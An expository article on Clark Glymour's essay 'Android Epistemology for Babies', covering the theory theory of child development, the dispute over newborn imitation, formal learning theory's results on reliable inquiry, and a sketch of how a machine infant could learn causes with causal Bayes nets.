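# Clark Glymour's "Android Epistemology for Babies"

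## The essay and the book it answers

*Android Epistemology for Babies* is an essay by Clark Glymour on how children come to know the world and whether a machine could come to know it in the same way. It appeared in 2000 in the philosophy journal *Synthese* (volume 122, pages 53 to 68), in a double issue with an editors' note by Michael Bishop, Richard Samuels and Stephen Stich. Glymour is a philosopher of science at Carnegie Mellon University who began with formal accounts of how evidence confirms theories. On his university page, *Clark Glymour*, he describes later work with Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines on computer methods for inferring causes from statistical data, and with Kevin Kelly on formal learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can eventually get right from a stream of data.

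"Android Epistemology for Babies" answers *Words, Thoughts, and Theories* (1997), in which the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff defended the theory theory, the view that children learn by forming, testing and revising theories, as scientists do. Glymour thought they were probably on the right track and certainly worth following. His essay traces the philosophical background of the rival account, dismisses some philosophers' objections, and argues that the book left artificial intelligence an interesting task that nobody was working on. It also sketches how a machine might begin that task by learning causes.

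Glymour starts with a puzzle about psychology. He says the field had spent decades comparing people with some standard of rationality and concluding that they fell short, yet every child learns a language, everyday physics, commonsense psychology and many causal facts, and no machine of 2000 came close. "If we're so dumb, how come we're so smart?" he asks. He is impressed less by what people know than by the fact that they learned it. He would therefore make Alan Turing's test harder. Turing's test requires a machine to pass for a person in conversation. Glymour thinks a machine with intelligence like ours should be able to learn to converse, in any human language, from the data available to any child.

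### What counts as a theory

The claim that babies have theories means little until someone defines "theory" more precisely. Gopnik (1996) tried to define it in *The Scientist as Child*, a paper that shares its title with the book's second chapter. In her sense, a theory is a coherent system of abstract entities and laws, and its vocabulary differs from that of the evidence. For example, astronomers see lights move across the sky, and their theory attributes that movement to elliptical orbits. A theory also commits its holder to a view of what exists and what must happen, so a violation seems impossible and not merely odd.

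Such a system can predict things that played no part in its construction, whereas a mere generalisation only extends the pattern already observed. Its holder can also use it to judge which evidence matters and to explain things. Gopnik thinks the satisfaction of a good explanation evolved to get people to build theories, much as orgasm evolved to get them to reproduce.

Theory revision also typically follows a course. At first, people who hold a theory dismiss contrary evidence as noise. Then they add special-purpose patches, which save the theory but make it less coherent. A replacement often grows from an idea already at the edge of the old theory, as Darwin took selection from animal breeding, and people may apply it only to the troublesome cases before they see how widely it applies. At some point in this period, they go through a burst of experiment and observation, much of it unfocused.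 For Gopnik, the essential point is that evidence causes the change, however indirectly, which distinguishes learning by theory from maturation and from simply absorbing what adults believe.

Gopnik and Meltzoff apply the scheme to three domains: appearances, action and kinds of thing. They also claim that the problems a child is working on affect which words the child learns early, and that the words adults use prompt the child to reorganise the theory.

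### Madelyn's first six years

Glymour's example is his daughter, Madelyn Rose, who was six when he wrote the essay. He presents a timetable of child development as her biography, but he takes it from developmental psychology rather than from his own records of her, and he does not cite individual studies.

On this account, Madelyn could from birth tell nearby objects apart, judge whether there was one or several, and treat an object as the same thing while it moved continuously in view. By six months she could identify an object again after it had passed out of sight along a simple path, such as a straight line. She also expected vanished objects to be where she had last seen them, even where experience repeatedly proved her wrong. She had stopped making this mistake by 12 months, and by 18 months she re-identified objects more or less as adults do. Crawling helped her learn to re-identify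 objects, and her judgements about hidden objects improved at about the time she learned a word for absence, "gone".

She took longer to understand other people. Around nine months she started to grasp that an object looks different to someone sitting elsewhere, and by three she knew who could see what. She did not understand until later that a belief, her own or anyone else's, could be false.

The experiments behind this last step are the best part of Gopnik's case. Researchers showed children a candy box that turned out to hold pencils and asked what another child, who had not looked inside, would think was in it. Four-year-olds said candy, but three-year-olds said pencils. Three-year-olds who had fallen for the trick themselves insisted afterwards that they had known about the pencils all along, which looks a lot like a scientist dismissing awkward data as noise. Children show a similar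 pattern in understanding desires at a younger age. When an experimenter grimaced at goldfish crackers, smiled at raw broccoli and held out her hand for more, 18-month-olds gave her broccoli, but 14-month-olds gave her crackers.

These results show children holding consistent wrong views before right ones. It is harder to establish whether evidence causes the change. Gopnik reports that children with more siblings understand false belief sooner, perhaps because siblings give them more examples of people who disagree, but this is a correlation. Virginia Slaughter's training study is better evidence, because two weeks of relevant counterevidence reliably produced the change in children aged three and a half.

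Glymour's timetable includes the claim that Madelyn was born knowing how to imitate some facial expressions, which was respectable in 2000 but has not held up well. Meltzoff and M. Keith Moore had reported such imitation in 1977, and Gopnik relies on their later finding of it in infants 42 minutes old. A newborn who copies another person's expression without being able to see its own face must already have some mapping between other people's bodies and its own inner states. For Gopnik, that mapping is the child's first theory of mind, which all later experience revises.

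Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016) then followed 106 infants, testing them at one, three, six and nine weeks with nine gestures and two non-social displays, and found no imitation of any gesture at any age. The babies put out their tongues more often at an adult who did so than at one who opened her mouth. This is the classic test, and the result would have looked like imitation in a study that compared only those two gestures. But, as Scientific American explained, the babies were just as likely to put out their tongues in response to the other seven gestures.

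Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, pooled 336 results from 26 papers and found a fairly large positive average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. Earlier reviewers had blamed failed replications on 13 differences in method, but none of these explained the variation in results. The research group running the study did explain it, with six of the sixteen groups consistently finding imitation. Small, imprecise studies also tended to report the large effects, which is a common sign that null results go unpublished. Davis and colleagues leave open whether the successful laboratories do something right that nobody has identified or whether the effect is an artefact. They are not neutral, since all of them had worked on the 2016 study, but their results partly support each side.

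Some studies still report that newborns imitate. Simsir, Engur and Yılmaz tested 50 newborns within 72 hours of birth, with blinded scoring, and found that they matched tongue protrusion. But the study compared only tongue and mouth movements, the comparison that the 2016 result put in doubt, and tongue protrusion may be a baby's response to anything interesting. Richmond, Parrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the dispute in *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation*, when a large replication across many laboratories was still to come. In *The development of play face mimicry*, Zijlstra, Riddell and colleagues (2026) put reliable mimicry of happy expressions at about seven months, or five when the infant hears a matching sound.

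So newborn imitation is an open question, and nobody should now rely on it as Gopnik did in 1996. Without it, the theory theory loses its best evidence about where the child's understanding of minds begins, but keeps the evidence that two-, three- and four-year-olds replace one view of the mind with another. Glymour's argument needs children to start with something, though it need not be the ability to imitate.

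### The Einstein machine

An accurate list of stages, even one that ends in the truth, does not show that anybody has learned anything, since caterpillars also go through stages. Glymour illustrates this with the Einstein machine, a device he adapts from Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*. The machine prints E = mc after its first hundred data points of the right sort, E = mc³ after the next hundred, and E = mc² from the 201st onward. Faster data bring the right answer sooner, and cutting off the data before the 201st point prevents the machine from reaching it. But no data will make it print any other equation, even in a world where another equation is true.

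Glymour says many psychologists hold a modular view of children, on which development follows a fixed course that experience triggers but does not direct. He compares it to decompressing a file. On this view, a child raised in a world where solid objects pass through one another, or where things cease to exist when nobody is looking, could not adapt. Gopnik and Meltzoff, by contrast, expect that a child who grew up on a space station without gravity would arrive at a different but correct everyday physics.

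Glymour agrees with the obvious reaction, that the machine is stupid and Einstein was clever, but adds that from another point of view they differ only in degree. Each inquirer would end up with the truth in some of the ways the world might have been. The machine would do so only in worlds where E = mc². The Einstein of popular legend would do so in far more worlds, but still only in those where the truth was suitably beautiful and simple. Glymour compares only the range of worlds each can cope with, not insight, understanding or what goes on inside. Gopnik has a similar picture of the mind. She thinks a theory-builder allows far more possible relations between input and the child's beliefs than a module such as vision does, though still fewer than logic would allow.

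Drawing the line this way weakens some of Gopnik's evidence. In the actual world, the machine and the inquirer may pass through the same stages and finish in the same place, and extra data speed up both. The sibling finding therefore fits either view, as does the fact that Slaughter's training brought the change forward. The details of the training study help Gopnik more, because evidence about perception and desire also improved the children's understanding of belief, and the improvement spread to related matters such as where people get their information. But a sufficiently elaborate fixed programme could produce the same pattern. Studying a child raised in a different world would distinguish the two views, but Glymour concedes that raising children in a simulated world, though possible, is probably impermissible.

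### From Carnap to naive physics

Glymour traces the modular view to Plato and to a group of twentieth-century logicians. Bertrand Russell, in *Our Knowledge of the External World*, and C. I. Lewis, in *Mind and the World Order*, held that the senses deliver raw material, that the mind supplies logic and a scheme of definitions, and that objects, space and time are logical combinations of what is sensed. Neither worked out the details, but Rudolf Carnap did in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928). His basic elements were whole momentary experiences, and his only basic relation was the recollection that two of them are similar in some respect. From these he defined the senses, objects, space and time. He also gave "fictional procedures" for constructing each item, and Glymour credits him with realising that he was in effect writing a program. Nelson Goodman later explored other starting points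 in *The Structure of Appearance*, but nobody followed up the procedures.

The last topic is naive physics, the artificial intelligence researcher Patrick Hayes's project to write down in logic what every adult knows about everyday solids and liquids. Adults know, for example, that containers hold things, that a thing behind a screen is still there, and that objects keep their identity while their properties change. Developmental psychologists study the same topics, and Glymour remarks that the two groups ignored each other.

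The contents of these books are a matter of record, but their place in a history of the modular view is Glymour's interpretation. He more or less admits this when he says it takes "only a twist of perspective" to see these systems as descriptions of a modular mind. The twist is a large one. Glymour observes that the philosophers had nothing to say about learning, and leaving learning out of a theory is different from claiming that development follows a fixed course. Carnap described his work as reconstruction and justification, never plainly as psychology. The link to Hayes runs through Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who was once Carnap's student, but that does not show that Hayes's project came from Carnap's.

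Gopnik had already told the story differently. She likens the early attempt to define everything in terms of sense data to the empiricist psychology of her own day, and traces the opposing tradition to Noam Chomsky's return to Kant and Descartes. She claims Carnap's late work, in which science replaces one language with another, as an ancestor of the theory theory. Her account therefore links Carnap to both empiricist psychology and the theory theory. The genealogy is useful for the parallels it brings out, but it is poor evidence about who influenced whom.

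### A name for the missing project

The essay's title reuses the name of *Android Epistemology*, an anthology that Glymour, Hayes and Kenneth Ford edited in 1995. According to Glymour's publication list, they also contributed a chapter on the subject's "pre-history". Epistemology is the theory of knowledge, and android epistemology studies what possible machines, including human beings, could know and how they could come to know it. For a philosopher who thinks of the mind as a computer, a theory of how babies learn is part of this subject and should eventually take the form of a procedure that one could run.

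Glymour found the book lacking here because theory theorists suggest that children carry out algorithms for inquiry but "give no hints about the content of learning algorithms" or about how these could reliably succeed. Gopnik had acknowledged in 1996 that nobody knew whether a computational procedure determines what a child will think next, given the child's present theory and the next piece of evidence, or much about how it would work. Glymour thought the psychologists had nevertheless collected enough to get started. The known stages of development might not identify one algorithm, but they would rule out a great many, because any candidate would have to make Madelyn's mistakes in roughly the same order before it got things right. He called this problem the logical centre of android epistemology, and wrote that as far as he knew there was no serious movement in artificial intelligence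 to work on it, and no funding.

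## Philosophical objections and what learning theory proves

Answering Glymour's complaint requires saying exactly what a child's learning algorithm contains. Glymour lists its parts: an initial theory; rules for elaborating, retracting or revising that theory in light of data; rules for getting new data and for attending to some data while neglecting the rest; and meta-rules for changing the rules. Once somebody fills in these parts, a mathematician can work out in which possible worlds the algorithm would end up with the truth.

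Glymour thinks that putting the problem this way also disposes of several philosophical objections to the theory theory. He calls those objections "largely drivel" and does not always answer them.

### Objections answered and objections mocked

For most of the twentieth century, philosophers held that there is no logic of discovery, meaning that there are rules for testing a hypothesis but none for coming up with one. If they were right, there would be no child's algorithm to find. Glymour replies that this objection looked quaint because machine learning had advanced and scientists in many fields were already using automated methods. That is a fair answer to the claim that such rules are impossible, since one working program refutes it. But Glymour does not name a program that had invented a new concept, as a three-year-old must when she first grasps that a belief can be false.

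Another objection is that evidence underdetermines theory. Any finite body of data fits indefinitely many theories, and Einstein called scientific theory a "free creation", so it seems strange that nearly all children end up with Madelyn's view of objects and people. Glymour answers that babies who start from the same initial theory and run similar algorithms on similar data will agree, no matter how many other theories fit the data. They can agree even if the algorithms involve some chance or differ from baby to baby, provided the data are overwhelming compared with the options a baby can consider.

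This explains why children agree, but not why they are right, since a roomful of Einstein machines would also agree. Gopnik had made the same point about agreement, adding that scientists who work separately on the same problem with similar evidence often reach the same result at about the same time, which is why so many Nobel Prizes are shared. She relied on evolution to explain why children are right. Creatures that did not look for underlying causes and simple explanations, or that clung to refuted hypotheses, were presumably at a disadvantage. She admitted that it was still "profoundly mysterious" how evolution produced a system that matches the world.

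Glymour has less patience with commentators who hold that all real mental processes are conscious, so infants cannot be theorising unconsciously. He mostly ridicules this view, though he remarks elsewhere that individual adult scientists also do much of their thinking unconsciously. Gopnik gives a proper argument against it. Scientists can state their beliefs, but they seldom state the processes that led to them and are unreliable when they try, so conscious reflection is unlikely to be what gives science its power.

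Glymour describes the objection from Wittgenstein but doesn't answer it. According to this objection, a theory has to be in a language, an infant's theory would have to be in a private one, and a private language is impossible. Glymour could easily have replied that Gopnik uses "theory" for a system of representations and rules, which need not be sentences of any spoken language. He could have added that Wittgenstein was arguing against a language that nobody else could possibly understand, whereas psychologists work out what infants expect by watching where they look and reach. A determined Wittgensteinian would still deny that such expectations amount to a theory, and Glymour's essay contains no argument that would persuade him otherwise.

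### Ravens and reliable learning

Glymour gives more attention to the objection that no algorithm can reliably reach the truth. He finds the claim in Plato's *Meno* and the proof in the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. A standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* also uses, is the claim that all ravens are black.

Suppose an ornithologist examines ravens one at a time, and the first *n* are all black. Her data so far are the same whether every later raven is black or the next one is white. If she stops now and announces that all ravens are black, she is wrong in the second case, however large *n* is, but if she never stops, she never gives a verdict. So no method is guaranteed to stop after finitely many ravens with the correct answer.

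If she is no longer required to stop, she can converge to the truth in the limit, which means that in every world there is a stage after which she makes no more errors. She says "all ravens are black" as long as every raven she has seen is black, and "not all ravens are black" from the first exception onwards. If all ravens are black, she is right from the start. If the first exception is the *k*th raven, she is wrong until she sees it and right from then on. No single stage works for every world, because *k* can be arbitrarily large. If all ravens are black, she also never knows that her answer is final.

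Glymour states the ancient argument a little carelessly. He says the philosophers deny that any algorithm "converges" to the right answer in every world, but the ornithologist's method does converge in every world, in the sense he goes on to recommend. The argument works only against a method that must stop and give the right answer.

The example also assumes that any non-black raven will turn up eventually. Without that assumption, some ravens could be white even though the ornithologist only ever meets black ones. Her data would then always match the data from a world where all ravens are black, so no method could be right in both worlds. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, addresses this harder problem by looking for a weaker standard that a method can still meet.

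Glymour describes two ways of relaxing the sceptic's standard. One is to require success in fewer worlds. If the ornithologist knew that any non-black raven would be among the first hundred, she could be certain after checking those hundred whether all ravens are black. Theory theorists need such a restriction anyway, since they claim only that children would learn the essentials in a range of worlds that they have never properly described.

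The other is to require only eventual success, without any signal that the learner has succeeded. One such standard is convergence in the limit, which mathematicians use to study language learning. Others are weaker. Kelly and Glymour (1989), in *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth*, distinguished a learner that reaches the whole truth all at once from one that eventually settles each question correctly but may never have all its answers right at the same time. Relaxing the standard in either way lets a method learn logically stronger hypotheses.

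These results refute the claim that reliable learning is impossible, though they do not show that children are reliable learners. A learner can hold any number of false theories and still reach a true one, so the philosophers' favourite anecdote, that even Newton's well-confirmed theory turned out to be false, does not show that reliable learning is impossible.

These guarantees also don't cover speed, which matters a good deal to a child. A method that is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually could take a thousand years, and Madelyn had six years. Nor does the guarantee favour sensible methods. Suppose a second ornithologist says "not all ravens are black" for the first million black ravens, for no reason, and only then adopts the sensible rule. She also converges to the truth. Wesley Salmon made this kind of complaint about Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, as Schulte (2015) recounts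 in *From Learning Theory to Particle Physics*, and Kelly suggested adding further standards of success.

One such standard counts changes of mind. The sensible ornithologist changes her mind at most once, while the perverse one may do so twice, which is a reason to prefer the sensible rule. But this standard puts no limit on how many ravens either of them must see. A theory of how children learn from a few years of patchy data needs results on how likely the learner is to be wrong after a given number of observations, and Glymour's essay has none.

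### When the concepts change

Gopnik and Meltzoff claim that children replace whole groups of concepts as they grow up. Many philosophers see this as a further reason why reliable learning is impossible. On their view, which Glymour traces from C. I. Lewis to Hilary Putnam, the world and a conceptual scheme together determine what is true. A learner who changes concepts therefore changes which sentences are true, so it is hard to see how anyone could reliably learn the truth.

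Glymour thinks this picture of truth is wrong, but he argues that reliable learning is possible even if it is right. The learner may eventually settle on one scheme and converge to the truth within it, or it may switch between schemes forever and converge to the truth within each. For example, someone might count whales as fish among sailors and as mammals among zoologists. She would never settle on one scheme, but she could still stop making mistakes by the standards of both.

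Glymour supports this with mathematics. In *Inductive Inference from Theory Laden Data*, Kelly and Glymour (1992) allowed truth, grammar and even what the learner can observe to depend on the conceptual scheme, and proved necessary and sufficient conditions for a method to determine the status of a given sentence. Only some problems meet these conditions, so a learner can sometimes succeed even if the relativist is right that truth depends on the conceptual scheme. Nobody can tell whether children's conceptual changes are among the solvable cases until someone describes those changes much more exactly.

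Glymour extends the claim even to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose account of scientific revolutions owed something to Jean Piaget's work on children. Over lunch in the 1970s, Glymour and the philosopher Hartry Field were arguing about whether Kuhn believed that electrons came into existence when scientists began to believe in them. Kuhn walked past, so Glymour asked him, and Kuhn said that of course he did. According to Glymour, one can still ask which methods are reliable in a world where that happens.

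### Why adults look irrational

Glymour suspects that it is a mistake to puzzle over why psychologists find adults reasoning so badly when children reason so well. The theory theory says that children's methods reliably reach the truth in a range of circumstances, and a reliable method need not obey the rules that philosophers and psychologists call rational.

His main example is neglect of base rates. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and each independent observation is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After one favourable observation, its probability is about 3 per cent, but someone who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds will put it at 75 per cent. After ten such observations, the correct probability is 99.8 per cent and that person's estimate is 99.998 per cent, so the mistake hardly matters. Similarly, looking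 for confirming instances is often an efficient way to test a hypothesis, although textbooks call it a bias.

Some apparent errors may depend on how people understand the question. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if D then 3". Logically, they should turn over the D and the card with a number other than 3, but many choose the D and the 3. Peter Turney pointed out to Glymour that this usual response is rational if people take the rule to mean that a 3 is more likely when there is a D.

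Unlike adults, children also have plenty of evidence about the things they need to understand and are not competing with other researchers. Gopnik (2004), in *Finding our inner scientist*, gives a different explanation, which applies to mistakes at any age. She guesses that people often reason correctly from assumptions that do not suit the case. Children, for example, tend to assume that the evidence they happen to see is representative, which is true often enough to serve them well.

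Glymour's defence works best when data are plentiful. It is weaker for a doctor with a single test result, because ignoring the base rate then raises the estimate from 3 per cent to 75 per cent.

### Rival explanations

The theory theory's best critics knew the evidence well, but Glymour wrote as if its opponents were mostly philosophers who disliked evidence. Those critics included Stich and Bishop, who helped write the issue's editors' note.

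Stich and Nichols (1998), in *Theory Theory To The Max*, accept that Gopnik and Meltzoff's view is a serious contender but argue that rival views explain the same facts at least as well. For example, infants who have repeatedly found a toy under cloth A go on searching there after watching someone hide it under cloth B. Gopnik and Meltzoff treat "it will be where it appeared before" as an auxiliary hypothesis that the infant adds to patch a failing theory. But infants sometimes make the same mistake when the toy at B is in plain view. Infant rhesus monkeys also go through the same changes in detail at two to four months, and few people would credit them with auxiliary hypotheses. A simpler explanation is that the parts of the brain that plan actions and inhibit old responses are still maturing.

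Stich and Nichols also deny that raising children in a different world would settle the matter, as Gopnik and Meltzoff claimed and Glymour more or less agreed. A module need not produce one fixed theory. On Noam Chomsky's account of language, a child is born with a system of settings, called parameters, and what the child hears determines each one. Fifteen parameters with three possible values each allow 14,348,907 outcomes, and 25 allow about 847 billion. If a child on another planet learned the local physics, a defender of modules could say that it was among the available options, and if the child failed, that it was not among them. The result could more easily count against the theory theorist, because a world that scientists could understand and children could not would suggest that the two learn differently.

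This is a good argument against treating the experiment as decisive, but it also exposes a weakness in the modular view, which predicts nothing if it fits every outcome. A modular theory that listed its parameters would be as easy to refute as its rival. Glymour can accept most of this argument, since he says the views differ only in degree. By his measure, a module with 847 billion settings is far from an Einstein machine. If so, the label "theory theory" tells us little, and what matters is which worlds a child can learn and by what procedure.

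Glymour offers no reply to Stich and Nichols's evolutionary argument. Much of what infants learn first, such as that objects move continuously, has been true for as long as there have been animals. Two-day-old chicks can keep track of hidden objects, and our ancestors must have been able to do so long before anything like scientific reasoning evolved. Natural selection would have been unlikely to replace a dependable old system with a more flexible and fallible one. It might more plausibly have kept the old system for the permanent features of the world and added theory revision for the features that vary. Stich and Nichols admit this is not conclusive, since a single system might take fewer resources to maintain.

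Gopnik's evolutionary argument does not fully answer the objection. She notes that across species, large brains go with long immaturity and flexible behaviour, and suggests that childhood evolved for learning. That may well be true, but it does not show that infants use the same flexible methods to learn things that never change. The two-part system is a problem for her claim that it is "theories all the way down". It is much less of a problem for Glymour, because his algorithm needs an initial theory, which an older system could provide.

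### Which scientist is the child like?

Bishop and Downes (2002), in *The theory theory thrice over*, ask what the child is supposed to resemble. If the child is supposed to resemble an individual scientist, they think the claim is false. Gopnik and Meltzoff's child goes through the whole course of theory revision alone, whereas scientists divide this work between them and most never propose a new theory. If the child resembles a scientific community, it is not clear what it would mean for a community to develop concepts, and the child has nothing like the community's many conflicting opinions. The remaining option is an idealised "Superscientist" who does everything herself, but she is fictional, so comparing children with her is no longer an empirical hypothesis.

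Gopnik had anticipated the point about divided labour. She argued that scientists divide their work because their evidence is hard to get, not because they think differently from children. A baby can investigate space with its mother and some mixing bowls, but physicists need Congress to fund the search for the Higgs boson. Bishop and Downes answer that, whatever the reason for the division, the whole process still does not take place in each scientist's head. Gopnik suggested to them in correspondence that scientists might experience parts of it vicariously through other people's publications. They reply that scientists have no time to work through everyone else's research, and that if just trusting it is enough, any adult who follows the science news would count.

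Glymour openly compares children to "the ideal scientists imagined in old fashioned philosophy of science", who have endless leisure and no need for tenure. This ideal is the Superscientist, but his project makes her less of a problem. Once someone writes an idealised learner as an algorithm, researchers can run it and compare its mistakes with children's. This is an ordinary empirical test, and it doesn't require a comparison with real scientists.

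Bishop and Downes also argue that the theory theory cannot explain why science gets things right, since many scientists use the same mental equipment to defend false theories all their lives. Learning theory partly answers this objection by showing in which worlds a given method would reach the truth, but someone still has to specify the method.

The later criticism in Faucher, Mallon and colleagues' *The Baby in the Lab-Coat* applies more to Gopnik than to Glymour. They are willing to grant her account of young children but argue that science depends on norms and teaching, which her account leaves out. Most people who know that DNA is a double helix, for instance, accept it on authority and could not give the evidence. Gopnik had argued that modern science arose late because it depended on new instruments, better communication and more leisure. Faucher and colleagues object that China had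 all of these much earlier without developing science as we know it.

Gopnik came to agree with Glymour's original complaint. She wrote in 2004 that there was "only one problem with the theory theory", which was that nobody had much idea how scientists learn. Ten years earlier, she would have left that problem to the next generation, but she now thought that causal Bayes nets, diagrams of causes and effects joined to probabilities, had begun to solve it. She explained how by comparing causal learning with vision. The brain works out a three-dimensional scene from two flat images by assuming that both eyes are looking at the same objects. If they are, geometry rules out most of the scenes that could have produced the images. The assumption is false for the paired photographs in a View-Master toy, so people see depth that is not there. She proposed that children learn about causes in a similar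 way, by making assumptions that are usually true and that leave far fewer possibilities to consider.

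## How a machine infant could learn causes

Near the end of his essay, Glymour sketches a procedure a machine infant could use to learn causes. He offers it as a possible solution to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed in 1969 as a difficulty in logic.

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to prove that a plan would work. One of their plans was to look up someone's number in a telephone book and dial it. The proof failed because no premise ruled out the possibility that looking up a number makes the telephone disappear. They had to add a premise that anyone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Since most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties might need nearly 100,000 such premises. In its original sense, the frame problem is how to avoid writing them all down. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of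 Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan judges that logicians have more or less solved it by formalising a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Glymour uses "frame problem" in a broader sense, which Hayes resisted but many AI researchers had adopted. In this sense, the problem is how an agent can feasibly pick out the few features that affect the result of an action. Madelyn learned that pulling a blanket brought her the toy on top of it, but she also pulled the blanket when the toy was lying beside it. The result depends on the toy's position but not on the blanket's colour, and an infant that checked every such feature before acting would never act. An infant that knows what causes what can ignore nearly all of them. Glymour therefore treats the frame problem as a question of how an android can feasibly acquire and use causal knowledge.

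### Why association is not enough

Every feature of the world is associated with many others, and most of these associations are not causal. In *Learning Causes* (1998), Glymour gives the example of smokers' yellow fingers. Someone who sees yellow fingers can rightly predict a higher risk of lung cancer, but making everyone wear gloves would not prevent any cancer. Similarly, Pavlov's dogs could not know whether the bell caused dinner, dinner caused the bell, or something else caused both.

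Glymour complains that most psychological models of causal learning ignore this distinction. They derive from the Rescorla–Wagner model, a rule from research on conditioning. On each trial, the learner adds up the strengths of all the cues present, compares the total with what actually happens, and adjusts each of those cues by a fraction of the error:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of a cue, ΣV is the total strength of the cues present, λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not, and α and β set the speed of learning. Suppose αβ is 0.1 and all strengths start at zero. If an infant kicks and cries and a parent comes, the error is 1, so the strengths of kicking and crying each rise to 0.1. If the same thing happens again, the error is 0.8, and each strength rises to 0.18. If she then kicks silently and nobody comes, the strength of kicking falls to 0.162.

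These strengths are useful for prediction but can be a poor guide to action. When Madelyn kicked and cried at night, lights came on before a parent arrived. If the lights came on when, and only when, a parent was coming, the rule would eventually give the lights all the strength and crying none. A machine that treated these strengths as causal would try to summon its parents by switching on the light.

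Glymour thinks people can use associations to learn about mechanisms. He therefore sees a false choice in other psychologists' conclusion that people learn causes by recognising mechanisms and hardly use associations at all. He uses an example from the psychologist Diana Baumrind, in which English villages with more unmarried people had fewer field mice because unmarried people kept more cats. Somebody who did not know that cats affect mice could still notice that, among villages with the same number of cats, the number of unmarried people was unrelated to the number of mice. If they also knew that cats do not cause people to stay unmarried, they could infer that cats affect mice, and so learn part of the mechanism from associations.

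### Causal Bayes nets

A causal Bayes net makes this kind of inference precise. It consists of a diagram and a probability distribution. The diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops, and the distribution gives the probability of every combination of values.

The Markov condition connects a causal diagram to the probabilities of its variables. It states that a variable is independent of everything that is not among its effects, given its direct causes. In Baumrind's villages, the number of cats screens off the number of unmarried people from the number of mice, meaning that the last two are independent once the number of cats is fixed. The condition applies only if the diagram includes every common cause of its variables. It follows mathematically if each variable is a function of its causes and the outside influences on the system are independent of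 one another.

The condition also simplifies calculation. If kicking causes crying and crying brings a parent, then:

P(kick, cry, parent) = P(kick) × P(cry | kick) × P(parent | cry)

To infer a diagram from data, a learner usually also needs the faithfulness condition, which assumes that the only independencies in the data are those the Markov condition implies, so causes never cancel each other out exactly. Glymour (1999), in *Rabbit Hunting*, describes a dispute over such a cancellation. In Texas and Georgia, randomly chosen groups of newly released prisoners received monthly payments for six months, and after a year they were no less likely to have been rearrested than other released prisoners. The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments reduced crime. They supposed that the payments also discouraged work, which increased crime by exactly the same amount. Hans Zeisel,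 a sociologist on the supervising committee, resigned in protest. Faithfulness favours Zeisel's simpler explanation, that the payments had no effect on rearrests.

Exact cancellation is very unlikely among causes that vary freely. But faithfulness often fails in systems where causes fully determine their effects, and Glymour admits that many everyday causal relations may be nearly deterministic. A learner that knows the time order can rely on a weaker assumption.

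The diagram also shows what would happen after an intervention, an action that sets one variable from outside and changes others only through it. Deleting every arrow into that variable, and no others, represents the intervention. Wearing gloves, for example, deletes the arrow from smoking to yellow fingers but leaves the arrow from smoking to cancer.

### One hundred nights

Glymour's machine infant starts with a fairly small set of features. It records which features are associated and the order in which they occur, and drops the direct link between any two whose association disappears once a third is taken into account. It then forms more abstract features and repeats the process. Glymour gives no numbers, so the following example, which covers 100 nights, is invented.

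| | Nights | Parent comes |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking and crying | 40 | 36 |
| Kicking only | 10 | 1 |
| Crying only | 10 | 9 |
| Neither | 40 | 4 |

A parent comes on 74 per cent of the nights when the infant kicks and 26 per cent of the nights when she doesn't, so kicking seems to bring the parent. But when she cries, a parent comes 90 per cent of the time whether or not she kicks, and when she doesn't cry, a parent comes 10 per cent of the time either way. Crying screens off kicking from the parent's arrival, so the infant drops the direct link between kicking and arrival. The Rescorla–Wagner model would also learn to give kicking no strength here, so Glymour cannot be objecting that the model never discounts a misleading cue.

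Three simple diagrams still fit the table. Kicking might cause crying, which brings the parent. Crying might cause both kicking and the parent's arrival. Or the parent's arrival might cause crying, which causes kicking. If the parent always arrives last, the third diagram is wrong. If kicking also starts before crying, only the first remains, and the infant concludes that her kicking makes her cry, which brings the parent.

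This conclusion depends on the closed-world assumption that no unnoticed common cause produces the observed associations. Suppose the infant is uncomfortable on half the nights. On those nights she kicks and cries independently, each with probability 0.89, and on other nights each probability is 0.11. Her parents respond only to crying. These figures produce almost exactly the same table, although kicking has no effect in this case.

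The infant can find this out by kicking on nights chosen without regard to how she feels. A parent should come on 74 per cent of those nights if kicking causes crying, but on only 50 per cent, the average for all nights, if discomfort causes both. Kicking because she is uncomfortable would not be a proper test, since discomfort would still be causing the kicking. She could also discover her mistake without intervening if she learned to notice discomfort, because kicking and crying are independent on nights when her discomfort is the same.

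With more features, the associations alone can sometimes reveal a hidden cause. Suppose noises outside make her cry and a loose blanket makes her kick. If kicking caused crying, she would cry more on nights when the blanket was loose, and if crying caused kicking, she would kick more on noisy nights. Suppose neither happens, the noises and the loose blanket are unrelated, and kicking and crying still go together. Then something she has not noticed must cause both. *Learning Causes* gives the general form of this inference, which relies on both the Markov and faithfulness conditions.

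The lights are harder for the procedure to interpret correctly. They come on after the crying and before the parent arrives, and once they are on, knowing about the crying doesn't help the infant predict whether a parent will come. The procedure would therefore wrongly conclude that crying turns on the lights and the lights bring the parent, much as the Rescorla–Wagner model assigns all the associative strength to the lights. But the causal learner's mistake also implies that switching on the lights would bring a parent, so the infant could correct it by trying the switch once.

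Once the infant has a good diagram, planning is easier, because she needs to consider only the possible causes and effects of what she is doing. How she chooses the features is less clear. Ten features allow about four billion billion loop-free diagrams, so she needs a short list or a very good way of searching. Glymour keeps the search small by having her add features one at a time, and he assumes that babies are born with some set of natural kinds, though nobody knows how large. This partly postpones the problem of relevance. As Shanahan's encyclopedia entry recounts, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action.

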